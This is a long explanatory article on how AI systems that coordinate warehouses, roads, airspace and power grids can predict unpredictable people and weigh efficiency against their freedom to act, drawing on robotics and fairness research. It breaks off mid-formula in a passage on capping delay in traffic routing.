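# How AI systems that coordinate shared infrastructure should treat unpredictable people

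## Shared infrastructure and the people an AI coordinator does not control

Roads, airspace, power grids and warehouses are shared infrastructure. Many parties use them at once, and the capacity one party uses is unavailable to the others. Software has allocated this capacity for decades, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work. A coordinator is an AI system that assigns routes, speeds, slots or power across shared infrastructure. An uncontrolled person is someone who uses or operates the same infrastructure and whose actions the coordinator can predict or influence but not command. These people often do things the coordinator neither predicted nor requested, so designers have to decide in advance how it should respond.

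### A worker on the robot floor

Amazon's robotic warehouses are one example. Low robots, which the company calls drives, carry shelving units to stations at the edge of the floor, where people take items out or put them in. Stinson (2019), in *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers*, studied these floors from inside the company. A typical floor has tens of thousands of square cells and thousands of drives. People normally stay off the floor, but products fall from the shelves, bottles break, and drives run over the mess and shut down, so someone has to walk in.

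A worker who enters the robots' area wears a transmitter. One technician in California told Amazon that he activates an "access path" on his vest before going in. Robots then slow down or change route to avoid the area, and any that come too close stop. Fortune (2019) described a belt that did much the same. The practice has lasted. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* shows a vest halting robots at a site in Kent with more than 3,000 of them.

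Suppose the worker fetches a fallen toy, notices another one two aisles over, and turns toward it. Stinson saw workers add detours like this. The coordinator can stop every robot, reroute them around her, or keep them moving based on a prediction of where she will walk.

Stopping everything is the simplest choice. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), a paper on planning for warehouses where robots wait on human pickers, has every robot hold its position if the planner finds no collision-free plan before the time limit for a step. Working out which robots could safely keep moving would mean solving further planning problems over exponentially many subsets of the fleet. The paper's simulations model delays but not collisions with people. They show that frequent planning failures can sharply reduce the work completed. With human workers added, some standard planners completed less than a tenth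 of the tasks they managed at their best.

Rerouting costs less, and how much less depends on where she is. Stinson replayed real blockages in about 600 simulations of four warehouses, got 300 usable results, and fitted a formula to them:

loss of throughput ≈ 0.02 + 1.42 × (share of travel cells blocked) + 0.72 × (share of station-queue cells blocked)

Throughput is the number of items leaving the floor per unit of time. With 5 percent of travel cells and 10 percent of queue cells blocked, the formula gives a throughput loss of about 16 percent. It accounts for roughly 69 percent of the variation between runs. Stinson disguised the data to protect company secrets, so the effect sizes are only illustrative. The more useful result is that a blocked lane leading to a station reduces throughput far more than a blocked cell deep in storage. Any reroute also involves some guesswork. Amazon Science's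 *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* explains that optimizing all the paths together would take too long, so each robot's planner uses a forecast of congestion.

Keeping the robots moving disrupts work least if the prediction is right, but can injure the worker if it is wrong. The evidence for relying on prediction is thin. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics tested four models that forecast fleet movement 60 seconds ahead. The model that tracked position best was still off by 8.68 meters on average, even though the data included the robots' destinations. Its inputs describe robots and their surroundings on the floor, but not people walking there. Most warehouses do not track workers' positions in real time either, because the hardware for everyone is expensive, as Li and colleagues note. So it makes sense that the vests combine the other two options, stopping robots close to the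 worker and rerouting those farther away.

The example also shows the difference between deference, human override and automatic intervention. Deference means that the coordinator gives way to a person's instruction or action even when its own estimate favors something else. Stopping the robots is deference if the forecast predicted that the worker would turn back, but not if the forecast already favored stopping. A human override is a person stopping, replacing or declining what the automated system chose, as when the technician halts a drive or a driver ignores a suggested exit. In automatic intervention, the system blocks or replaces what a person chose, as when a car brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator. An override does not require deference, since a stop button wired directly to the motors works whatever the coordinator estimates.

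### Operators, independent users and bystanders

How much an AI coordinator should defer to a person depends on that person's role. Operators have authority over the system itself. They include the shift lead who can pause a robot floor, the engineer in a grid control room and the supervisor of an air traffic center. Their organization has made them answerable for the outcome, and they often have context that the software lacks. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists storms, fires, protests and events like the Olympics among the things that can upset a grid operator's plans. Operational rules also name a lead operator in advance, which helps when two instructions conflict. A coordinator should therefore follow an operator by default, up to the limit of that operator's authority. A shift lead's authority to give up an hour's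 output does not imply authority to switch off the robots' obstacle sensors while people are on the floor.

An independent user runs their own vehicle, aircraft or home for their own purposes. Drivers, pilots and householders answer to the law and to their own contracts, and the coordinator does not employ them. They decide where to travel or how warm to keep the living room, and they live with much of the result. US aviation rules go further and make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. Users have a strong claim to make these decisions, but it covers only their own affairs. A driver who refuses a suggested exit gains no say over anyone else's route, whereas an operator's refusal can change the plan for everybody. The coordinator should treat the driver's refusal as a fact to plan around.

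Bystanders, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi or a visitor who opens the wrong warehouse door, have no authority over the system and no dealings with it. They have agreed to nothing, nobody has trained them, and they may not know that a coordinator exists. They are still entitled to physical room, even if they behave foolishly, and machines must give it to them without relying on their cooperation. Amazon's Proteus robot, which operates outside the fenced floors, is a fair example. Fortune (2022) described a green beam ahead of the robot; when a person steps into it, the robot waits until they have moved.

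The worker in the aisle does not fit neatly into any of these roles. Her vest gives her an operator's power over the robots nearby, but none over the fleet's schedule. She may be breaking a site rule when she leaves her reserved path, but the robots still must not hit her, because everyone keeps the bystander's claim whatever other role they hold.

### Why behavior looks erratic

To the coordinator, the worker's detour is just a departure from the expected path. At least four quite different causes could produce it.

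A person who acts unpredictably may have made an error. A worker on the floor can see only a few feet ahead, and Stinson describes two people who entered from opposite sides, met in the middle and accidentally cut the floor in half, trapping robots on both sides. Neither knew what the other was doing. The right remedy is for the coordinator to give people information early enough to act on and leave enough slack to undo the mistake. Taking the choice away would be excessive, since a person who has made an honest error would usually pick the better path once they saw it.

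An impaired person, such as a drunk driver or a worker with heat exhaustion, may not take in a message at all. Stress can impair healthy, competent people in some of the same ways. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) draw on crisis research showing that people under stress make more misjudgments, have narrower attention and cope less well with complexity. They also warn that constant alerts can overload an operator. So the coordinator should slow nearby machines, leave more space and bring in another person. The case for automatic intervention is also strongest here, because an impaired person's actions are poor evidence of what that person wants.

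She may also have information the system lacks. The monitoring application Stinson studied showed only the obstructions that a robot's camera had picked up. A spill could go unnoticed for a long time while robots tracked it across the floor, until several of them failed. If a worker smells detergent and blocks an aisle that looks clean, she is right to do so, and a coordinator that reopened it would send robots into the spill. The coordinator should act on her warning first, then ask about it and add the answer to the map.

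Finally, the behavior may be a deliberate strategy by someone who understands the rules and does what they reward. It need not be malicious. Managers at the sites Stinson visited tracked how long each problem had sat on the floor, which encouraged workers to get on and off quickly, even if their route disrupted traffic. A driver who has learned that automated cars always brake has a similar reason to cut in front of one. Explaining the effects to these people is unlikely to help much, because they may already know them, and yielding more generously encourages them to do it again. Changing the reward does help. Stinson suggested scoring the access paths by the disruption they cause.

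In the first few seconds the coordinator usually cannot tell which cause is at work, but it should make room for the person in every case. The cause matters for what happens in the next few minutes and for the rules that the site adopts later. If the system treats a person who knows something it doesn't as simply mistaken, it ignores a warning. People will also learn to exploit the system if it mistakes strategic behavior for impairment.

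### Advice and direct control in late 2026

How much of this is a problem today depends on how far coordinators already act on their own. Sharma and Pursiainen classify human oversight by what the person does. People may have no routine role, may watch and interrupt, may have to approve each action, or may set the goals and limits within which the software works. One infrastructure can use all four arrangements at once.

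On public roads, software has almost no direct control over a stranger's car. Adaptive traffic signals, ramp meters and variable speed limits use sensor data to manage whole corridors. Drivers are legally required to obey them but can still choose not to. Navigation apps only advise, though an app with enough users can move traffic from one street to another. Direct control mostly comes with ownership. Robotaxi companies, for example, dispatch and route their own cars, but they share the road with drivers who haven't agreed to be coordinated. Traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles is called mixed autonomy. Researchers have also tried to influence the human drivers indirectly, as in a test that put 100 specially equipped cars into ordinary highway traffic.

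People still manage air traffic, with support from software. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that human planners and controllers are ultimately responsible for safety, and that the main limit on capacity is how much airspace controllers can monitor. Supervisors also decide when to split a block of airspace into smaller sectors or merge it again. In 2025 Mussi and colleagues found no integrated tool to help supervisors make these decisions. They propose an AI system that could either recommend a sector plan or put it into effect automatically. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's planned AI will at first inform controllers and leave decisions to them, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy*. A computed route for a crewed airliner therefore still passes through a controller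 and a pilot, either of whom can decline it.

Power grids vary the most in how much they leave to people. Some balancing and protection has to happen within milliseconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen assign it to full automation because people are physically too slow. When a line overloads, control-room engineers have time to try out remedies by hand in a simulator. They have until what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy needs 8, the engineer has 12 minutes to choose. AI mostly advises at this stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It gives evidence for and against a range of options, so the engineer can compare them instead of just accepting or rejecting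 a single answer. Householders take part through programs in which a utility turns down an air conditioner or delays a car's charging, typically under a contract that lets them opt out.

Direct control goes furthest in warehouses, because one company owns both the floor and the machines. *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company also has about 1.5 million workers. Most of the robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or a package, according to an interview with an Amazon vice president in Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). A central coordinator assigns the mobile robots' tasks, and no human approves each trip. It is different for the people who run the buildings, who get advice. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Eluna as an AI system meant to help them make better-informed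 decisions. People have also begun to instruct the robots, and the mobile robot in BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) responds to conversational prompts. People still take over when the machines fail. Huxiu reports that in early 2025 Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to take an item from a shelf, but about 19 percent of requests went to human workers because the software could not plan the grasp, and the shelf then had to make an extra trip.

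## Predicting people who behave erratically

A coordinator that keeps its robots moving around a worker must predict where she will walk, and its predictions must stay useful when she does something odd. One common approach assumes that she is trying to get somewhere but may make mistakes along the way.

### Noisy rationality

Noisy rationality is a model of people in which better actions are more likely but any action can occur. If Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, the probability that they choose it is

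P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β)

The noise parameter, β, sets how randomly the person chooses. The probability of each action is exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value, divided by the sum of exp(Q/β) over all available actions. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the person picks the better action with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. At β = 4 they are 1.65 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.62. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches zero, and 0.5 as β becomes very large.

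Many papers call this model Boltzmann rationality and use the inverse of β, so that a larger number means a less random person.

For someone walking to a known place, Q is usually the negative of the distance left to cover. β is then also a distance, and its effect depends on its size relative to the difference in length between the paths. A worker with a β of 1 meter takes the direct path over one 2 meters longer 88 percent of the time. The model is appealing because it needs a map and a guess about the worker's goal, but no recordings of how people move in that building.

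### Updating the forecast while watching someone

A single fixed β has to serve both for the worker who walks straight to a fallen toy and for the one who wanders. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot estimate β while it watches. Their method, confidence-aware prediction, goes through the same steps with each new measurement:

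1. The robot measures how the person moved and works out which action that was.
2. For each of about ten candidate values of β, it computes how probable the action was under the formula.
3. It multiplies the weight on each candidate by that probability, then rescales the weights to sum to one.
4. It evens out the weights a little, so that older observations gradually count for less.
5. It runs the formula forward from the person's current position, averaging over the candidates. This gives a probability for every place she could be at each future moment.
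6. The planner rejects any path that at some moment has more than a 1 percent chance of a collision.

This example uses only two candidates, β = 1 and β = 4, with equal weight, and leaves out step 4. A step toward the toy is worth 2 and a step away is worth 0. Before the robot has seen anything, it gives a 75 percent chance that the worker steps toward the toy. She steps away, which had a 12 percent chance at β = 1 and a 38 percent chance at β = 4, so the weight on β = 1 drops from 50 percent to 24 percent. After three steps away, that weight is down to 3 percent, and the robot gives a 63 percent chance that her next step is toward the toy. The change in the forecast is small for one step but compounds over several. If she faces the same choice three times, the chance that she goes toward the toy every time is 68 percent at β = 1 and only 24 percent at β = 4. The region the robot must avoid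 therefore spreads out quickly.

Fisac and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person's behavior, rather than as a judgment of the person. This interpretation fits the case of the worker who smelled detergent, because only the robot's map was wrong. With a wider forecast, the robot gives her more room, but the spill is still missing from its map.

Their experiments tested this situation with 48 recorded walks by sixteen people in three set-ups. A simulated quadcopter flew through the same space as each recording played back. The experiments compared a robot that updated β with two that kept it fixed, one at 0.1 (very high confidence in its model) and one at 20 (very low confidence). In the paper's inverse notation, these values are 10 and 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal included in the robot's model, all three robots did about equally well.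 When people had to step around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. It also reached its destination sooner. In the last set-up, people walked to two goals included in the model and then to one that wasn't. All three robots kept similar distances, but the updating robot finished several seconds faster.

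These results are encouraging for a method that adjusts a single number, but the tests used recordings, which cannot react to the robot, so they leave out people who dodge, stop or play with it. The 1 percent limit is also looser than it sounds, because the planner treats the risk at the most dangerous moment on a path as the risk of the whole path. This tends to underestimate the risk, and the planner relies on frequent replanning to compensate.

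Later work extended the method to more people. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) applied it to two robots and two people, with the robots planning in a fixed order of priority. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples on a graphics processor. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 meters, this produced 125 forecasts a second for one person and 11 a second for five people.

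With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the open floor and the robot became too cautious, a mild case of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera classed as standing still. That is reasonable for most people most of the time, but it means the forecast no longer accounts for someone who is standing still and suddenly bolts. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and a model that fit the people's behavior poorly, and they noticed that people often changed course because of the robot.

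A predictor also takes time to regain confidence that a person is behaving predictably. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) analyzed a predictor that initially rates a pedestrian as 90 percent likely to be moving at random. If the pedestrian is actually walking straight, they calculated, the predictor needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds of observation to become 90 percent sure of it. At an ordinary pace, the pedestrian walks roughly 4.5 to 16 meters in that time, and many encounters between a person and a machine end sooner.

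### Errors that repeat

Raising β can make a forecast vaguer, but no value of β makes the worse action more likely than the better one. The model therefore cannot represent someone who reliably takes the worse action.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the shortest, yet the commuter takes route A four days in a row. With a fixed β, noisy rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others. If the system also updates β, the forecast spreads over all three routes. That is safer, but the system then reserves room on two routes that the commuter has not used.

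Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies. A policy, π, is a rule that says what the person does in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect to earn:

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π)/β)

Good policies start with more weight, but a policy of always taking route A starts with some too. Each day the person takes route A, policies that would have led to a different route lose weight, so by the fifth day the forecast gives route A a high probability. The number of possible policies is enormous, so in practice one neural network generates a range of them and a second learns to predict the next action from what the person has done so far.

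Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Across three kitchen layouts, the ordinary noisy-rationality model predicted people's next moves no better than random guessing. The policy version predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players, even though it was not trained on any human games and had to adapt within an episode of less than three minutes.

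This large difference is strong evidence against using noisy rationality alone for tasks where people form habits. It does not show that the policy version would work on a road. Everyone in the game knows the objective, while a coordinator often has to guess what a driver wants and can easily mistake a habit for a preference. The method also still assumes that people are fairly close to optimal. Better prediction helped cooperation less than one might expect. Software partners trained with the policy version outperformed those trained with noisy rationality, but letting them remember the other player's earlier moves added little. Those cooperation tests used an imitation of a human player.

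*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary with the situation. The model can then describe a worker who is predictable in an open aisle but erratic at a crowded junction. It is easier to compute, but the better action remains the most likely one in every situation, so the model would still mispredict the commuter.

Other repeated errors come from the limits of the body. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built simulated partners that try to do well but see and act late. Each partner works from observations that are on average 80 to 110 milliseconds old, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to move, and then pauses for 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can act again. It also misses small changes in speed and angle. The delays vary from moment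 to moment but always make the partner late, an effect that symmetrical noise would not reproduce.

To check how realistic these partners were, Simmons and colleagues compared 20 people with 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents, each playing a spacecraft-landing game alone. Across 22 features of play, the constrained agents were at a statistical distance of 4.12 from the people and the unconstrained agents 7.41, where zero means identical. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, so even the constrained agents were easy to tell from people. People pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 for the constrained agents and 6.1 for the unconstrained. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt and the constrained agents only 131, so the delays added to those agents were apparently still too short or too simple.

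A system trained with such partners performed about as well with new simulated partners as systems trained by the two strongest existing methods. All the systems did worst with the delayed partners, which suggests that standard training partners are too easy. A study with 100 human players is planned, but for now the benefit for real people is a hypothesis.

### Planning for everything a person could do

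A coordinator can avoid guessing a person's intentions by using a worst-case reachable set, which contains every position the person could reach within a given time. If the coordinator assumes only a maximum speed, the set is a circle around the person with a radius of speed times time. ISO 13855, a machine-safety standard, uses 2 meters per second in any direction. At that speed, the circle has a radius of 1 meter and an area of about 3 square meters after half a second. After three seconds, the radius is 6 meters and the area is about 113 square meters, which would cover the whole room in which Lu and colleagues ran their robot if the person stood in the middle.

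A machine will not run into a person if, until it has stopped, it stays out of the area the person could reach. This holds for drunk, confused and malicious people alike, because it depends only on the assumed limit on the person's speed, the measurement of their position, and the machine's brakes. The area grows with the square of the time the machine needs to stop. A robot arm that can stop in a fraction of a second can often avoid it, but a truck usually cannot, because the area would cover every lane around the truck.

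Bansal and colleagues developed a method that falls between this and a probability forecast. It uses the human model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. It then discards the unlikely actions, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes everywhere the person could go. In the robot's model in one simulated test, a pedestrian was heading for one of two goals, but the pedestrian actually walked straight between them. A forecast that weighted the two goals by probability gave too little weight to the middle, and the robot collided with the pedestrian. The area predicted by the new method included the middle, and the robot went around safely. Trials with a real robot and a person gave similar results.

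The probability forecast in that test updated its estimate of the goal but not of β, so the result does not count against confidence-aware prediction. The sorted set also has a limit, because the model must at least correctly identify which actions are likely. If it classifies a sudden turn as unlikely, the set leaves the turn out.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction starts from recorded errors. It takes any predictor, good or bad, and measures how much room to leave around its forecasts. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic procedure for a car and a pedestrian. Collect N recorded walks that the predictor did not train on. For each walk, note the largest gap between the predicted and the actual position. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick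 number k, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the failure rate that the designer will accept. That error becomes the radius of a tube around each new forecast. With 99 walks and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 meters, the car keeps 0.8 meters more than its normal margin, and the next pedestrian will stay inside the tube for the whole walk with a probability of at least 90 percent.

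The guarantee holds without any theory of how people think, as long as the new walk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that only chance distinguishes them. Recordings from a calm weekday are of little use for predicting how people will walk on the night of a football final.

Even when that condition holds, the coverage guarantee is an average over people. If one worker in 20 always behaves erratically, a tube with 95 percent coverage can miss that worker every time and still meet the guarantee. This may be the method's most important weakness for a coordinator that must handle erratic people, and recording ordinary workers for longer would not fix it. Calibrating separately for different situations would help, if the system can tell the situations apart in time.

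The amount of space depends heavily on how the calculation treats time. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the permitted failure rate equally among the future time steps. With a 5 percent limit and 20 steps, each step may fail only 0.25 percent of the time, which requires at least 399 recordings and produces wide regions. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) scales the errors at different steps and calibrates them together. Its regions for simulated pedestrians were much smaller and still valid. *CRISP* (2026) uses the structure of the skeleton to shrink the regions further for whole-body movement. At a 90 percent target, it had the tightest regions for 13 of 15 types of activity, and its coverage stayed close to the target.

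The statistical method may matter less than the data. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that conformal prediction and another technique gave almost identical sets when independent data were plentiful.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) directly compares conformal prediction with the worst-case assumption of 2 meters per second. At every step, the robot arm checks that it could still stop fully without touching the person. With conformal regions, the space it had to avoid was 7.6 times smaller in volume, or about half the reach in each direction if the shapes were the same. The paper puts the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 120 years of continuous operation, with 99.999 percent confidence.

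This is much stricter than the 5 or 10 percent in most of the literature, and it shows that conformal methods can reach the range that safety standards require. But the figure assumes that a person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's reach and moves like the people in the test data. Thumm and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for the relevant safety level. They also warn about guarantees that hold only inside a neural network's internal representation. An earlier method of that kind was designed for 95 percent coverage but achieved 79 percent in physical space.

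They add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, because exchangeability is likely to fail on them. When the monitor detects one, the system uses its previous forecast for a while, which reduced interruptions by 24 percent in real operation. An erratic person is likely to produce unfamiliar inputs, so safety in practice depends largely on the monitor and on how soon the robot stops once the old forecast runs out.

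People who react to the machine cause a deeper problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may not cross in front of an accelerating one. If the car calibrates its tube on slow driving and then uses the result to drive faster, its recordings no longer show how pedestrians will behave. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the tube, which changes the driving again. Their solution is to change the driving in small steps. The car starts with a generous radius, perhaps 2 meters, drives that way for a while, and recalibrates. Before it changes its driving, it enlarges the radius by the maximum distance the change could shift a pedestrian's path.

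That preserves the guarantee, but only if there is a known limit on how strongly people respond. A person who freezes or bolts at a slight change in the car's speed may exceed any limit a designer would think reasonable. Two related methods also recalibrate repeatedly. In simulations with two and three agents, the method in Binny (2025), *Who Moved My Distribution?*, improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how a crowd would react to the robot's latest plan and calibrates on the simulation. The margin is then only as trustworthy as the simulated crowd, so the method again needs a good model of people.

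### Learned models of human traffic

On roads, models of driver behavior are increasingly learned from data. Standard traffic simulators have long used simple rules for following and changing lanes, or replayed recorded trips. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), such rules capture overall traffic patterns but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary. The simplest learned alternative is behavior cloning, which trains a network to match what recorded drivers did in each situation. Training minimizes the average error, so a maneuver that occurs once in 10,000 moments barely affects the result. A network can therefore score well overall and still be almost unable to predict an emergency swerve.

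An open-loop test can hide this, because the model predicts a path from a starting situation and gets no further feedback. In a closed-loop test, the model acts at every step and each action affects the situation it faces next, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the recordings never covered. A coordinator needs closed-loop testing because its own decisions change what drivers do next.

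*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap in driving software that learns by trial and error. Some drivers yield and others cut in when faced with the same space between two cars, so a predictor that outputs a single future will often be wrong. Sudden cut-ins and emergency braking are also too rare in training for the software to learn good responses. The paper's system generates several possible futures for the surrounding traffic and uses physical limits to steer its training toward dangerous cases. In simulations calibrated to recorded traffic, it was safer and more efficient than the standard methods it was compared with.

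Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, tested what happens when software treats a prediction as certain. In their motivating example, an automated car assumes that a neighboring car will stay in its lane, and the two collide when the neighboring car changes lanes. Their planner measures how uncertain each prediction is and gives more weight to nearby vehicles. It then judges each option by its worst outcome within a range of plausible behavior, which widens as uncertainty grows.

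The table shows the share of simulated trips completed without a collision.

| Planner | 2 lanes | 3 lanes | 4 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the uncertainty (Cheng and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P-DRL, treats predictions as certain | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| MAPPO-PIS, treats predictions as certain | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| MVCM, fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the learned planner nor the fixed rules ever crashed, so the planner's advantages were speed and comfort. It drove more smoothly on all three roads and finished sooner on two. Cheng and colleagues also tested the planner without its allowance for uncertainty in predictions. The cars were faster but a smaller share arrived safely, which supports the general point that a confident forecast can be worse than a vague one.

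When most of the simulated drivers were aggressive or normal and few were cautious, the planner took 20.9 time steps, compared with 18.2 and 19.5 for its two competitors, though its ride was far smoother. Cheng and colleagues reported no collision rates for that test. Their aggressive drivers were fairly mild, with a minimum gap of 1.6 meters instead of 2.0 and a randomness setting of 0.8 instead of 0.5. That is close to noisy rationality with a larger β. A driver who always misjudges the same merge, or who cuts in because automated cars have braked every time before, would be a different and probably harder test.

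## Weighing system efficiency against a person's freedom to act

A forecast gives the coordinator a probability that a worker will turn back or that a driver will cut in. How the coordinator should use that probability depends on its objective, the quantity it tries to minimize or maximize. If that quantity is total delay, the objective gives no weight to a person's freedom to act. Designers can account for that freedom by adding a penalty whenever the system overrules someone, by limiting what the system may do to any one person, or by measuring the options people still have and rewarding the system for preserving them.

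### Autonomy as a cost

A weighted sum adds up everything the designers want less of:

total cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × harm + w₃ × loss of autonomy

When a system minimizes a weighted sum of undesirable outcomes, the weights set how much of one it will accept to reduce another. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) describes a signal controller trained with such a sum for a simulated intersection with automated and human-driven cars. The sum has three terms: average delay, a safety penalty and unfairness. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' average waits divided by the longer wait, so it is 0.33 if human drivers wait 30 seconds and automated cars wait 20. The controller cut average delay by 24.1 percent compared with traditional methods. The sum could also include a term for drivers' freedom to act, such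 as a penalty each time the system overrules a driver.

The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a large enough gain on one goal can offset a loss on any other. Sekar and Nezamoddini replaced firm safety limits with penalties because their training method needs an objective that changes smoothly. A large enough reduction in delay can then outweigh an extra near-collision. Choosing a weight for autonomy is even harder, since nobody knows how many seconds of delay it is worth to let a driver choose her own exit. A weight that works in light traffic may also be far too low at rush hour, when much more delay is at stake.

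### The intervention threshold

For a single decision, though, the weighted sum gives a clear rule. Suppose a driver starts to pull out of a side road and her car can brake for her. With no intervention, the probability of harm is p, and the harm costs L. Overruling her always costs a. If the intervention turns out to be needless, it costs a further c in delay and annoyance. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of pL, and intervening has an expected cost of a + (1 − p)c. Intervening is therefore better when

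pL > a + (1 − p)c

which rearranges to

p > (c + a)/(L + c)

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. With c = 10 and a = 40, it is about 5 percent for a harm of 1,000 and 45 percent for a harm of 100. If overruling people carried no penalty, the thresholds would be 1 percent and 9 percent. Valuing autonomy therefore allows considerably more risk of a moderate harm before the system intervenes, while the system still acts early against a severe one. For a harm of 40 or less, the threshold is at least 100 percent, so the system never intervenes.

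The derivation assumes that intervention always averts the harm. If it works only half the time, L in the denominator becomes L/2, and the thresholds rise to about 10 percent and 83 percent. Intervention can also cause harm, for example when a car brakes hard and the one behind hits it. The term a should include this expected harm, because the risk exists whether or not the intervention was needed.

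The value of *a* should be smaller when the person keeps a right to override the intervention. It should also be smaller when the harm would fall on a bystander, because a driver's authority covers only her own affairs. It is also reasonable to lower it for someone who is clearly impaired.

A low threshold creates a problem for people whose behavior the system predicts poorly. Confidence-aware prediction widens its forecast when someone behaves unexpectedly, and a wide forecast usually includes some chance of a severe accident. That chance may exceed the 5 percent threshold. The system could then overrule the worker who smelled detergent, because the error in its map made her behavior look unexpected. Slowing the robots is a much better response to that kind of uncertainty than blocking her path, because it doesn't restrict her freedom. Designers can also use the threshold afterward to score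 how well a system chose its interventions.

### Limits on what one person can be made to bear

Suppose a coordinator can save 10,000 drivers 5 seconds each by holding one driver at a ramp for 30 minutes. The savings add up to almost 14 hours, so one that minimizes a weighted sum of delays would hold her, even if each of her minutes counted 27 times as much as anyone else's. Adding up effects across people creates this aggregation problem, in which enough tiny gains can outweigh a large loss to one person.

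One argument for a cap is that hardly anyone notices a 5-second delay, while a half-hour delay can mean a missed flight. Contractualists, philosophers who hold that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, compare complaints one at a time. No driver who would lose 5 seconds has as strong a complaint as someone who would lose half an hour, however many such drivers there are. The argument is particularly strong for people the system doesn't control, who never agreed to let the coordinator delay them.

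One objection is that caps can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that this happens if people repeatedly choose to prevent one person's large loss instead of many people's small ones. In the ramp example, suppose 10,001 drivers face the choice 10,001 times, and each of them is held once. Without a cap, each driver loses half an hour but saves almost 14 hours, so a cap that forbids the hold leaves each of them more than 13 hours worse off.

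That is a good argument against a strict cap on every trip, but it holds only if the burden rotates. At two trips a day, those 10,001 rounds would take nearly 14 years, and a ramp signal might hold the same commuter every morning, so she would never be among the winners. Capping each person's total monthly delay would protect her and still allow an occasional long wait.

*Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) raises a more general objection, that refusing to add up benefits would rule out virtually all ordinary activity, because almost everything people do puts someone at some risk of harm. Any car that a coordinator lets onto the road could kill someone, so if small benefits to many people could never justify a small risk of death to one, the coordinator would have to keep every car off the road. The objection rules out a cap of zero on risk, but not a cap on delay,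 because a coordinator can limit delay without stopping traffic.

In traffic routing, the cap takes the form of a hard constraint. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, formulate it like this, for people making the same trip:

minimize total travel time, subject to (slowest travel time)/(fastest travel time) ≤ K

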